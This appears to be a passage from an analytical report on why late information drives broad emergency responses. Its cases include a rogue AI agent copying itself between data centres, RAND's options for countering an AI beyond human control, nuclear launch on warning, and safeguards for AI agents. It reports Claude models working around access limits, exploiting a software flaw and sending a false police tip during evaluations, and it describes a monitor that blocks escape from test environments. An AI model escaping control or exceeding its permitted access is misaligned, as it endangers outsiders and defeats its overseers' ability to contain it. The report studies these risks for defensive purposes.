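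Late discovery is much more dangerous if the hazard multiplies, because a narrow response has limited capacity. Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and copies itself from one data centre to others, doubling the number it occupies every week, and the authorities can find and isolate 50 a week.

If the authorities start after five weeks, the agent occupies 32 data centres. A week later it would occupy 64, but the authorities isolate 50, which leaves 14. Those 14 become 28 the following week, and the authorities isolate them all. If the authorities start after six weeks, the agent already occupies 64 data centres. That number doubles to 128, the authorities isolate 50, and 78 remain. The total then rises to 106, then 162, and keeps growing, so the authorities never catch up at that rate. Doubling their capacity to 100 data centres a week would give them just one more week to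 start.

The narrow response fails here even though the authorities always know where the agent is and nearly all data centres are still clean. If there are 10,000 data centres, the agent occupies 0.6% of them after six weeks. Shutting down all 10,000 at that point would switch off 155 clean data centres for each occupied one.

But the authorities could instead disconnect one region or one company's data centres, or block some feature that all the agent's messages share, as the content filter did in the worm simulations. The fourth step requires the hazard to be almost everywhere, or so well hidden that nobody can rule out any place.

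### RAND's three options against a rogue AI

In November 2025 the RAND Corporation published *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), which examines what the United States could do if an AI outside human control has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. The three options are electromagnetic pulses from nuclear weapons, a global internet shutdown, and specialised AI tools to counter the rogue AI.

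A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the Earth produces a pulse that induces high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. A single detonation can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the field exceeds three quarters of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer therefore estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The detonations would also have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs time to recover after each one, though how much time is unknown.

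Vermeer names four conditions that would all have to hold for this option to make sense:

- The pulses would have to damage or disrupt enough of the equipment on which the AI depends.
- The United States would need enough suitable warheads, and the means to deliver them.
- The pulses would have to harm the AI's ability to achieve its goals more than humanity's ability to survive and fight back.
- Other nuclear powers would have to refrain from massive retaliation, although the detonations would look like the start of a nuclear attack.

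The first condition is uncertain because buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside, and large computing centres may have similar protection. The electricity grid is more exposed. Losing it could cut off the AI's power, but people would also lose power and much of what they would need to respond. Vermeer thinks it may be "extremely unlikely" that all four conditions could hold.

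An internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. One method would target the largest network operators, which tell other networks where to send data. If they all withdrew this information at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. The US government would need to control nearly all these operators, most of which are probably based abroad.

A second method would be to disable the 13 root servers at the top of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. This might be easier because nine of the 12 organisations that run them are based in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would still work for about a day. A capable AI could also use the numerical addresses directly, while most people don't know them. Disabling the servers might therefore hinder harmless users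 more than the AI.

The third method is physical disconnection. Networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points, and more than 600 submarine cables exist or are planned. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. The remaining traffic could take other routes, including satellites and private networks. None of the three methods would remove the AI from computers it already occupied, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

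The specialised AI tools would be more selective. Programs that Vermeer calls "digital vermin" would spread between computers and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI and delete it. These tools might lose if they are too restricted, but giving them enough freedom to win might let them escape control too. Their operators could give them entire data centres, which would be an important advantage over a rogue AI that had to steal computing power.

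Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable. The AI tools seem relatively more promising, but are still speculative.

This analysis is weak evidence that only very wide responses would remain, because Vermeer selected the options for their global reach and for how quickly one country could use them. Vermeer excluded non-technical measures and local ones, such as dividing up networks or cutting power to data centres. Vermeer also says that where authorities can identify specific targets, narrower options such as cutting power to a cluster of data centres would probably be better than a pulse.

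Vermeer's analysis is more useful as a warning that even the widest responses may fail. In the model with three options, the wide action failed only when it came too late. Against Vermeer's rogue AI, it might cause enormous collateral harm without stopping the AI. Vermeer recommends planning with other countries and companies before a crisis, so that they can respond quickly at local, regional and national levels.

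### Knowing who attacked

RAND also ran exercises to see what officials might want to do in a similar crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour sessions of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". Across the sessions, about 50 participants, including analysts and current and former government officials, played senior members of the US National Security Council.

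In the first half, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set one week later, investigators had traced the attack to uncontrolled AI agents that were spreading around the world.

The participants' preferred response depended mainly on who they thought was responsible. They saw an attack by China as an act of war that would call for military moves to stop China from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks. The government could not prepare to fight China while working closely with it, so a wrong guess about who was responsible could rule out the response it needed.

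Even a perfect map of the affected computers might not reveal who had attacked them, so this problem differs from not knowing where a hazard has gone. A wider action wouldn't necessarily help either, because the possible responses conflicted. The participants did identify some measures that would be useful regardless of who was responsible, including strengthening infrastructure defences and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised.

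Participants in all four exercises also worried about further attacks. They said uncertainty about whether more would come would push them towards more aggressive and preventive action, even if it was disruptive. This partly supports the idea that missing information leads to wider responses, but Smith and colleagues did not compare groups with more information to groups with less.

The participants asked for ways to shut down particular systems and doubted whether a nationwide shutdown was possible. In the second half, their ideas for attacking the AI ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They lacked a list of the most vulnerable systems and a reliable way to switch them off. Faster detection would not have provided the list or the means of shutdown, so a government may lack a narrow response because it never prepared one.

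### Launch on warning

Nuclear forces are a real example of the fifth step, in which people prepare a drastic response because they expect to have very little time. Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an incoming attack, before the first warhead lands. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and a missile from a nearby submarine takes less. Officers have to detect the launch, check the report, reach the president and pass on any order within that time, which may leave the president ten minutes or less to decide.

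Supporters of launch on warning want to make sure that a surprise attack can't prevent retaliation. Missiles in underground silos are vulnerable because the enemy knows exactly where they are. Suppose a country has 400 such missiles, and a surprise attack would destroy 90% of them. The country could fire all 400 if it launched on warning, but only 40 if it waited for the warheads to land. An enemy who expects it to launch on warning has less to gain from attacking, so the missiles still deter an attack despite being vulnerable.

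The owner of the olive grove could wait for a test and still cut down the trees afterwards. Here, waiting may mean losing the missiles, but nobody can recall them once they are launched.

Opponents point out that a country has other ways to protect its ability to retaliate. Suppose the same country has another 200 missiles on submarines that the enemy can't find. It would have 240 left after waiting, which should be enough to deter any rational attacker. Launching on warning would add little deterrence, and after a false alarm it would start the war it was supposed to prevent.

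Nuclear warning systems have raised serious false alarms. On 9 November 1979, US warning screens showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars and found no sign of an attack. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles after mistaking sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles.

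Launch on warning doesn't fit the original hypothesis very well. The attacked country could usually identify its enemy from the paths of the incoming missiles. Its response would be indiscriminate because of the weapons it uses, not because it had lost track of its enemy. Lack of time matters mainly because a country that waits may lose its missiles, much as waiting until the last turn could mean certain defeat in Payne's simulated nuclear crises.

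### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate warning system can produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare. Suppose real attacks occur on 1 day in 100,000, and the system detects 99% of them but also gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000.

Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, there will be one real attack on average. The system can expect to give 0.99 real alarms and about 100 false ones. The probability that any particular alarm is real is therefore

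0.99 / (0.99 + 100) ≈ 0.0098,

or about 1%. If a response began automatically after every alarm, it would begin by mistake about once every 2.7 years.

In the cost-loss model, a response to a 1% risk is worthwhile only if it costs less than 1% of the loss it would prevent. Disconnecting a single data centre for an hour might meet this condition. A nuclear launch has a more basic problem, because it can't stop warheads already on their way. Most of its benefit comes from deterring the enemy beforehand, and deterrence has already failed if the alarm is real.

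The result depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the alarm. If a political crisis raises the chance of an attack to 1 day in 1,000, and the system is otherwise unchanged, half of all alarms are real. The same signal can therefore deserve much more attention in a crisis, although soldiers on high alert may be more likely to misread harmless events.

Independent confirmation helps even more. Suppose a second sensor has the same accuracy, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first. The two sensors give false alarms on the same day once in a million days, or 0.1 times in 100,000 days. Together, they both detect a real attack 98% of the time. When both report an attack, the probability that it is real is 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.1), or about 91%.

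Shared errors remove most of this advantage. If a tenth of the first sensor's false alarms come from a cause that also triggers the second, such as a faulty computer that handles both signals, both will report a false attack about ten times in 100,000 days. When both report an attack, the probability that it is real then falls to about 9%. In 1979 the officers needed to check the sensors themselves, because every screen that received the training data would have shown the same attack.

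Confirmation takes time, so a delay earlier in the process can make a mistaken response more likely. If the first report arrives 20 minutes into a 30-minute missile flight, there may be no time to wait for the second sensor. The decision-makers then have to act on an alarm that is probably false or lose the chance to act. A late report can force this choice even if its information is accurate.

### Delegating authority in advance

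A government can save time by deciding in advance who may order a response if its leaders can't. In the late 1950s, President Dwight Eisenhower authorised some US commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time or means to consult the president. Without such an arrangement, an enemy might hope to prevent retaliation by killing a few leaders or cutting off their communications.

The drawback of delegating launch authority is that more people can start a nuclear war, and each may know less than the president about the wider situation. Suppose each person with this authority has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of launching by mistake. If their mistakes are independent, the risk of a mistaken launch over 50 years is about 5% with one such person and 39% with ten.

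Delegation can also give leaders more time. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, built in the 1980s, was meant to ensure retaliation if an attack killed the country's leaders. By most accounts, a crew in a protected bunker could order a launch only if the leadership had activated the system in a crisis, sensors had detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the crew had lost contact with the high command. A leader who knew that retaliation would follow anyway had less reason to act on an uncertain warning.

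Loss of contact means that no reply has arrived, which a broken cable could cause as easily as an attack. Because the system also required signs of nuclear explosions, it was much safer than one that relied on a timeout alone, but it still depended on the sensors and the crew's judgment.

A government that authorised an internet shutdown in advance would face the same difficulties. It would have to guess at the circumstances, and could easily overlook some of the collateral harm. It might be able to restart the internet after a false alarm, but the shutdown could seriously harm hospitals, payments and power stations in the meantime.

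### The shutdowns of October 2026

In October 2026, many website owners had to make a much less drastic decision of this kind. Researchers had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites (Booth and Down, 2026, *Flaw in PHP computer language leads to shutdown of websites around world*). Under certain conditions, an attacker could use the flaws to run commands on a website's server without logging in.

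MoveTheNeedle.news' *PHP security flaws force a global reckoning over website shutdowns* (2026) describes how the planned announcement went wrong. The flaws' identifying numbers leaked on 20 October, and PHP's developers released fixed versions on 21 October, a day earlier than planned. Many owners took their sites offline until they could install the update. The Dutch government suspended several of its main services, including DigiD, which people use to log in to government websites. Britain, Finland and France also suspended some services, and so did MoveTheNeedle.news.

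Delay contributed to the emergency. The first signs of one flaw appeared in 2024, and repairing it sooner might have avoided the rush. But at the time nobody had shown how to exploit it, and the developers had too few specialists and couldn't agree on a repair. The PHP Foundation, which funds much of their work, later called the delay "a structural failure".

Attacks had probably become faster as well. *Governments across Europe take sites offline over PHP security flaws* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a researcher who feared that AI would let attackers exploit the flaws instantly and on a large scale. Amazon later found that someone had tried to attack one of its decoy servers on 17 October, four days before the update.

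Taking a site offline was often sensible under these conditions. An owner couldn't tell whether attackers would choose that site, but going offline protected it either way. The owner could bring the site back after installing the update, but couldn't undo a data theft. Suppose a break-in does 100 times as much harm as a day offline. By the cost-loss rule, going offline for the day is worthwhile if the chance of a break-in before the update is above 1%.

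Going offline was harder to justify for owners who could update immediately. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to install the update first, to try temporary protections if they couldn't, and to consider going offline if those would also take too long. Whether going offline is justified also depends on whose losses the owner counts. When a government closes DigiD, most of the inconvenience falls on people who need other services.

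It is hard to tell afterwards whether the shutdowns were necessary. MoveTheNeedle.news points out that they were precautions and don't show that attackers had broken into the services. But an absence of break-ins wouldn't prove the shutdowns unnecessary, because the shutdowns and the rapid updates may have prevented some attacks. Researchers could learn more by comparing Dutch sites with similar sites elsewhere that stayed online, if they also knew how quickly each site was updated.

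Anthropic made a similar choice earlier that month. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form, exploited a software flaw, or worked around access limits on real websites. The company judged that the known cases had minimal impact. It still cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as Loupia (2026) reports in *Anthropic coupe l’accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests*.

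This response was broad given the small number of known cases, since it also affected evaluations that had caused no trouble. But Anthropic had taken more than two months to discover the false police tip, so it had little reason to expect to catch the next mistake quickly. The response mostly burdened Anthropic's own researchers, who could no longer test models on live websites, and it protected outsiders who had never agreed to take part. Anthropic could also restore access later.

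A narrower measure might not have been enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor that blocks an action if a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to be using live web pages when it sent the false tip, so this monitor might not have detected anything unusual.

The late discovery gave Anthropic a good reason to act broadly, but it may not have been the deciding reason. The company might have cut off access just as completely if it had found the false tip within an hour, because by then a model under test had already contacted the police about a real murder.

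## How can a response stay narrow when the delay cannot be removed?

A targeted action misses because the situation changes between the last observation and the moment the action takes effect. Designers can sometimes shorten that interval even when they can't detect a problem any sooner. Escort ships in the Second World War shortened it by switching to a different weapon.

### Looking again just before acting

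A ship hunting a submerged submarine tracked it with a sonar beam that pointed ahead, so at close range the submarine passed beneath the beam and the crew lost contact. The ship then had to steam over the submarine's estimated position, drop depth charges from its stern and wait for them to sink to a preset depth, which gave the submarine time to turn. The Hedgehog, which the Royal Navy introduced in 1942, threw 24 small bombs about 200 metres ahead of the ship while its sonar could still detect the submarine.

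Suppose a depth charge explodes a minute after the last sonar contact, and a Hedgehog bomb arrives after 20 seconds. The area where the submarine could be grows with the square of the delay, so it is nine times as large for the depth charge as for the Hedgehog.

A Hedgehog bomb exploded only if it hit something, whereas a depth charge could damage a submarine from several metres away. The Hedgehog still had a far higher success rate. According to commonly cited British figures, depth charges sank 85.5 submarines in 5,174 attacks (the half is a shared credit), or about one in every 60 attacks, while the Hedgehog sank 47 in 268, or about one in six.

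Fresher information explains only part of the Hedgehog's higher success rate. Most Hedgehog attacks came later in the war, when crews had more experience. A Hedgehog miss was silent, so sonar could keep tracking the submarine, while exploding depth charges disturbed the water for minutes. Crews also dropped depth charges on doubtful contacts, or just to keep a submarine from attacking, which lowered the success rate of depth charges.

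AI agents can also recheck what they know. Agents that work over many sessions keep notes, and old notes may be wrong. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 sessions between real users and coding agents. It found 40 apparent cases of an agent relying on an outdated fact despite evidence against it, with consequences such as a failed task or an unsafe change.

The program StateWise steps in when an agent proposes an action with outside effects. It changes or removes one note at a time and has the agent plan again, to find which notes the action depends on. It then checks those notes against the system's current settings, or asks the developer if the settings aren't enough to verify them. For example, an old note may say that anyone can overwrite a shared branch of code, although its owners have since protected it. An agent that trusts the note tries to overwrite the branch,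 but with StateWise it corrects the note and submits its changes for review. On a benchmark of 150 cases, agents with corrupted notes acted correctly 38.7% of the time alone and 93.3% of the time with StateWise. StateWise allowed no unsafe actions.

Checking everything takes time, and some checks are pointless. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, show that the right choice depends on the action as well as on the note. Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder that its notes describe as unused, and there is a 30% chance that the note is out of date. Leaving the folder alone costs 10. A check costs 1 and gives the right answer 90% of the time. By their formula, the best choice depends on the cost of deleting a folder that somebody still needs:

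- below about 16, delete it without checking;
- between 16 and 187, check first;
- above 187, leave it alone without checking.

Even after a favourable check, there is a 4.5% chance that deleting the folder is a mistake. If a wrong deletion would mean a loss of 1,000, the average loss from deleting would be 45. The agent should then leave the folder alone whatever the check shows, so it gains nothing by checking.

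Wang and colleagues built this rule into a program called AMV-Guard and tested it in a simulation with tasks such as sending messages. An agent that never checked its notes took a harmful action in 67% of cases. One that checked everything still did so in 24%, since checks could be wrong or unavailable. AMV-Guard let through no harmful actions, though harm occurred in 7% of runs if mistakes in the agent's original plan are counted. It also spent 38% less on checks than the agent that checked everything. Some of the added safety came from acting less often, as AMV-Guard went ahead in only 44% of cases, compared with 63% for the agent that checked everything. In a second simulation, a simplified version reduced harmful actions from 19% to 8%, but it also completed fewer tasks, 28% instead of 35.5%.

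A check can go out of date before the system acts on it, as one did at the start of Amazon's October 2025 outage. Many databases prevent this by making the condition part of the action, so that the server changes a record only if it is still the version the program read. The security agent could likewise send a command that disables an account only if the intruder's session is still open there. If the intruder has moved, the command does nothing and the agent can look again.

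### Slowing the hazard

If a hazard multiplies at a steady rate r, one case becomes e^(rτ) cases after a response delay of τ. The number of cases depends only on the product rτ, so making the hazard ten times slower has the same effect as responding ten times faster. The intruder who doubles the number of stolen accounts every half hour holds 16 after two hours. If each doubling took five hours, the average after two hours would be 1.3, and disabling a single account would often be enough.

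Williamson's *Throttling Viruses* proposes slowing computer worms by limiting how often a machine may contact others for the first time. A healthy computer mostly returns to machines it has contacted recently, whereas a worm tries as many new ones as it can. *Implementing and testing a virus throttle* (Twycross and Williamson, 2003) describes a working version. A computer can connect freely to the five machines it contacted most recently. Connections to any other machine wait in a queue, which releases those for one destination per second. If 100 connections are waiting, the program blocks all new ones from that computer.

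A worm that tries v new machines a second fills the queue in roughly 100/(v − 1) seconds. At 20 a second, this is 5.3 seconds. Twycross and Williamson measured 5.4, and five connections got out in that time. Their program stopped Nimda, a fast worm from 2001, in a quarter of a second, after a single connection. But a worm that tries only one new machine a second never fills the queue and can keep spreading.

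The limit applies to healthy and infected machines alike, so its action radius is very large, but it does little collateral harm. If it delays a legitimate connection, the user typically waits about a second. It also works even when nobody knows which machines the worm has reached.

*Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* estimates that a limit of one new connection a second would slow Nimda by a factor of 400, so a day's spread would take more than a year. The worm would still spread exponentially and people would still have to remove it, but they would have time to do so. The worm modelled on Code Red in the earlier simulations tried ten addresses a second, so the same limit would make it ten times slower. The blacklist of infected machines, which had to react within 20 minutes, could then take more than three hours to react.

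These estimates assume that every machine has the limit. If only three quarters have it, the rest still spread the worm at full speed, so the worm's growth rate falls only to about a quarter of what it was. Twycross and Williamson tested partial coverage on 16 computers. Without the limit, Nimda infected them all in just over 20 minutes, and it was no slower when a quarter or half of them had the limit. With three quarters covered, it infected about half the machines in that time and had not reached all of them after 70 minutes.

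The method also works only if the hazard behaves differently from everything else. An intruder who moves to a new account every half hour makes new connections no faster than an ordinary employee. A limit strict enough to slow that intruder would interfere with everyone's work.

### Boundaries and caps

A company can also limit how far even the widest response reaches. Suppose it divides its 1,000 accounts into 20 departments of 50, each with its own login system. The security agent can then lock one department, which reduces the action radius from 1,000 to 50. The agent only needs the intruder's department, and a two-hour-old report may still give the right department even when it gives the wrong account.

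*ANI-Gamut* (2026) tested AI agents that configured a network shared by several customers. The results suggest that boundaries built into the network can matter more than controls on the agent. Better tools made the agents more reliable but did not change the amount of collateral damage. The network already kept each customer's traffic separate, so a mistake with one customer's traffic could not affect another's. A list of forbidden commands, meant to prevent damage, had no measurable effect. With only 4 to 20 runs per condition, the experiment could easily have missed small differences.

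Boundaries fail when their designers overlook something that crosses them. Balthrop and colleagues mapped 382 computers at a large corporation, linking two machines whenever the same person had administrator rights on both. Some worms spread through these rights. The machines had so many links that protecting only the best-connected ones would have been useless. If one technician can log in to all 20 departments, an intruder who steals that technician's password can too. Strictly separating the departments would solve this, but the company would need more technicians and its departments would find it harder to work together, even when there is no intruder.

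Companies can also cap how much an automated system may change before it has to pause. The security agent might be allowed to disable 20 accounts in any four hours before it has to ask a person. The cap also limits repeated corrections, because it counts every account the agent disables while waiting for the first result.

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on many computers, limits how quickly it responds to missing feedback. When a computer stops reporting, Kubernetes moves its programs elsewhere, by default emptying at most one computer every ten seconds. If more than about half the computers in a zone stop reporting together, it slows to a tenth of that rate, or stops altogether in a small cluster. If no computers anywhere are reporting, it treats this as a failure of its own connection and moves nothing. Its designers reasoned that the more computers stop reporting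 at once, the more likely it is that the fault is in the system monitoring them.

A cap does the most harm when the emergency is real. If an intruder already holds 64 accounts and doubles that number every half hour, an agent that is allowed to disable only 20 can't catch up. The decision then passes to a person, who may be slow to answer, as in the example of the overloaded reviewers.

### Letting the nearest unit decide

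A headquarters that gets its reports late can leave decisions to people at the scene, as players of Brehmer's firefighting game could have done. The connection limit works this way, because each computer controls its own traffic using information that is milliseconds old. So does a primary relay, which disconnects a faulty power line without instructions from a control centre.

British escort groups found another way to use the best-placed observer. In a "creeping attack", one ship stayed far enough back to keep the submarine in its sonar beam and directed a second ship over it. The second ship could drop its depth charges using current information that its own sonar couldn't provide. Using two ships against one submarine left fewer to protect the convoy.

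Local authority has a less obvious drawback when units can't see one another's decisions. In the beer game, each player has full authority over one part of the supply chain and current information about its stock, yet orders swing widely. A similar problem can undermine a cap on how many accounts an agent may disable. Suppose each of the company's 20 departments has its own security agent with a limit of 20 accounts. If a faulty software update makes normal logins look suspicious everywhere, the agents could disable 400 accounts in total without any of them exceeding its limit. A shared counter would prevent this, but the agents would then depend on messages that might arrive late.

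### When stopping is dangerous

Spacecraft need the authority to act on their own because their operators are so far away. When something goes wrong, they normally use it to enter safe mode, shutting down everything they don't need to survive, pointing their solar panels towards the Sun and waiting for instructions. *NASA's Juno Back to Normal Operations After Entering Safe Mode*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes how the Jupiter probe Juno rebooted its computer, turned off nonessential functions and pointed its antenna towards Earth. By then, Juno had entered safe mode unexpectedly four times since arriving at Jupiter in 2016.

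Operators can usually bring a spacecraft out of safe mode, but how much is lost depends on what the spacecraft was about to do. Lakdawalla (2013), in *Juno is in safe mode, but okay and on course*, reports that Juno entered safe mode while swinging past Earth and stayed on course because it didn't need to fire its engine. According to JPL's *Juno Spacecraft in Safe Mode for Latest Jupiter Flyby* (2016), Juno later entered safe mode 13 hours before a close pass of Jupiter and collected none of the scientific data planned for that pass.

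Entering orbit is different because a spacecraft must fire its engine at the right time or it will fly past the planet. JPL's *NASA's Juno Spacecraft to Kick into Planned Autopilot* (2016) says that Juno's burn lasted 35 minutes and that a radio signal took 48 minutes to travel between Earth and the spacecraft. By the time controllers could learn that the burn had started, it would already be over. If Juno had stopped its engine to wait for instructions, the mission would probably have failed. Lakdawalla explains that engineers therefore disable fault protection, the software that triggers safe mode, during such a burn.

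In December 1998, fault protection on the NEAR spacecraft interrupted a planned 15-minute burn to match the speed of the asteroid Eros. The NEAR Anomaly Review Board's *The NEAR Rendezvous Burn Anomaly of December 1998* (1999) explains that the engine gave a normal jolt as it started. The sideways acceleration probably exceeded 0.15 metres per second squared. The software, which was set to stop the burn above 0.10, shut down the engine within a fraction of a second and put NEAR into safe mode.

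NEAR's instructions for this situation were missing a command, and the spacecraft began to tumble. It fired its thrusters thousands of times, used 29 kilograms of fuel and was out of contact for 27 hours. The operators had loaded a second burn for the following day, in case they could fix a problem within 24 hours, but NEAR flew past Eros. A later burn put it back on course, and it arrived 13 months late with almost no fuel to spare.

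The board concluded that the software should have ignored the accelerometers during the jolt, or at least tolerated a higher reading. The sensors were working and their data was current, so the false alarm came from a badly chosen threshold. NEAR survived because it could catch up with Eros later, but a probe that fails to enter orbit around Jupiter usually cannot try again.

Whether stopping is safe depends on what happens around the system while it waits. A driverless car can safely wait in a parking space but not in the middle of an intersection. Designers may need a different default for each stage of a task, such as stopping before an engine burn and continuing once it has begun.

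### Undoing an AI agent's mistakes

Holding or reversing an action is often easier in software, because a computer can save a copy of its files before an agent changes them. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets agents return to an earlier point in a task. It restores both the files and the agent's record of what it was doing, then adds a short note about what went wrong.

AgentRewind lets a model return to an earlier point in its work. On a test of 82 long engineering tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% when it could only carry on from its mistakes and 87.8% when it could go back. In one case, a smaller model ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote six files it was supposed to preserve. When it couldn't go back, it tried to recreate the files and got their contents wrong. Starting again from the beginning recovered the files but threw away finished repairs.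 With AgentRewind, the model returned to the moment before the mistake and kept the repairs, so the reversal was a narrow action.

AgentRewind had to restore the agent's memory and files together. When it restored only the memory, the success rate fell to 43.9%, lower than with no rewinding at all. AgentRewind also can't reverse anything outside the agent's workspace, such as a message or a request to another company's server.

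An alternative is to hold such actions until the end of the task. In *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the agent edits a private copy of the files and puts outgoing messages in an outbox. The system then checks the whole task before anything becomes permanent. This can reveal a problem that no single step shows, such as an agent that reads a password in a log, includes it in a summary and posts the summary to colleagues. In 45 risky tasks, an unprotected agent broke the rules every time. Existing kinds of protection stopped 14 of the violations, and Cordon stopped all 45. In separate tests, it typically undid local changes in about four milliseconds. But the outbox adds its own delay, which may be unacceptable if the message is an order to shut out an intruder.

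Undoing a mistake also requires feedback about it. *POLAR* (2026) describes how STRATUS, a group of agents that repair cloud services, records its actions and reverses them if a repair makes the service worse. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reports that STRATUS's success rate on two benchmarks was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents. If the damage took hours to appear, other programs might already depend on the faulty repair, and reversing it could do more harm.

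The problem is worst when an action succeeds but the confirmation gets lost. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two small language models on 12 business tasks, such as renewing a subscription. The models completed 83.5% of the tasks when nothing went wrong. When a confirmation went missing, they recovered in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Simply retrying duplicated an action, such as charging a customer twice, in 53.3% of trials. Commercial models also recovered less reliably than they performed under normal conditions.

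A well-known remedy for duplicates is to attach the same unique label to every attempt at an action, so that a server that has already handled that label ignores the repeat. This raised recovery from 40% to 100% for subscription renewals. But an agent can't make its actions safely repeatable without help from the systems it acts on, and only three of the simulated services recognised the labels. As a result, duplicates fell only to 45.4% of trials across all 12 tasks.

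Few AI agents have any such protection. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, found a way to reverse actions or stored information in only 27 of 435 works. Methods for undoing effects in the outside world, such as a payment, were even rarer.

### Should a faster machine or a slower person decide?

Some researchers would shorten the delay by removing people from the decision. Balthrop and colleagues argue that automatic limits will become essential wherever an attack or a chain of failures moves faster than people can respond. A faster response can also be more precise, because the hazard has had less time to move. Opponents of automating the decision worry that a system can act on a false alarm before anyone notices, and they would accept some delay so that a person can check.

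In the earlier model with three options, both sides can be right about different actions. As before, half of all alarms are real, and a successful intrusion costs 200. An agent acting alone responds after one minute. If it waits for a person, the response takes 16 minutes, but the person recognises every false alarm. The table gives the average cost per alarm, assuming a full lockout still works after 16 minutes.

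| Action | Agent acts alone | Agent waits for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Disable one account, at a cost of 1 | 10.5 | 80.3 |
| Lock every account, at a cost of 150 | 150 | 75 |

Waiting makes disabling a single account much worse, but it halves the harm from lockouts by preventing unnecessary ones. With these numbers, the company should let the agent disable single accounts immediately and require approval for a lockout.

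Waiting for a person helps only if that person knows something the agent doesn't. A person who approves every request adds a 15-minute delay without preventing anything. Peng and colleagues cite research showing that repeated requests for confirmation can encourage routine approval. A person under time pressure may also just accept the system's judgment, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado. A person is more likely to help if requests are rare and come with independent evidence.

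Companies already use AI agents to speed up repairs to their computer systems. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* reports that one agent, KRCA, cut diagnosis time by 77.3% over six months, and that another, XiHe, cut it by 25.8% across more than 3,000 incidents. A third, DualLane, had a 7.1% rate of errors caused by the agent itself after more than a year in use. All these figures come from the operators that built the agents, and nobody has independently replicated them. They also measure speed and accuracy rather than how many healthy machines the agents disturbed, so they are weak evidence that faster automation keeps responses narrow.

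The dispute is hardest to settle when a hazard spreads too fast for a person to respond and too widely for a targeted action to contain, as the Slammer worm did. One compromise is to let the system apply a mild, reversible measure everywhere, such as the connection limit, while people decide whether anything harsher is necessary. Even a mild measure needs thorough testing. NEAR's safe mode was supposed to be a harmless pause, but one missing command helped turn it into a 13-month delay.
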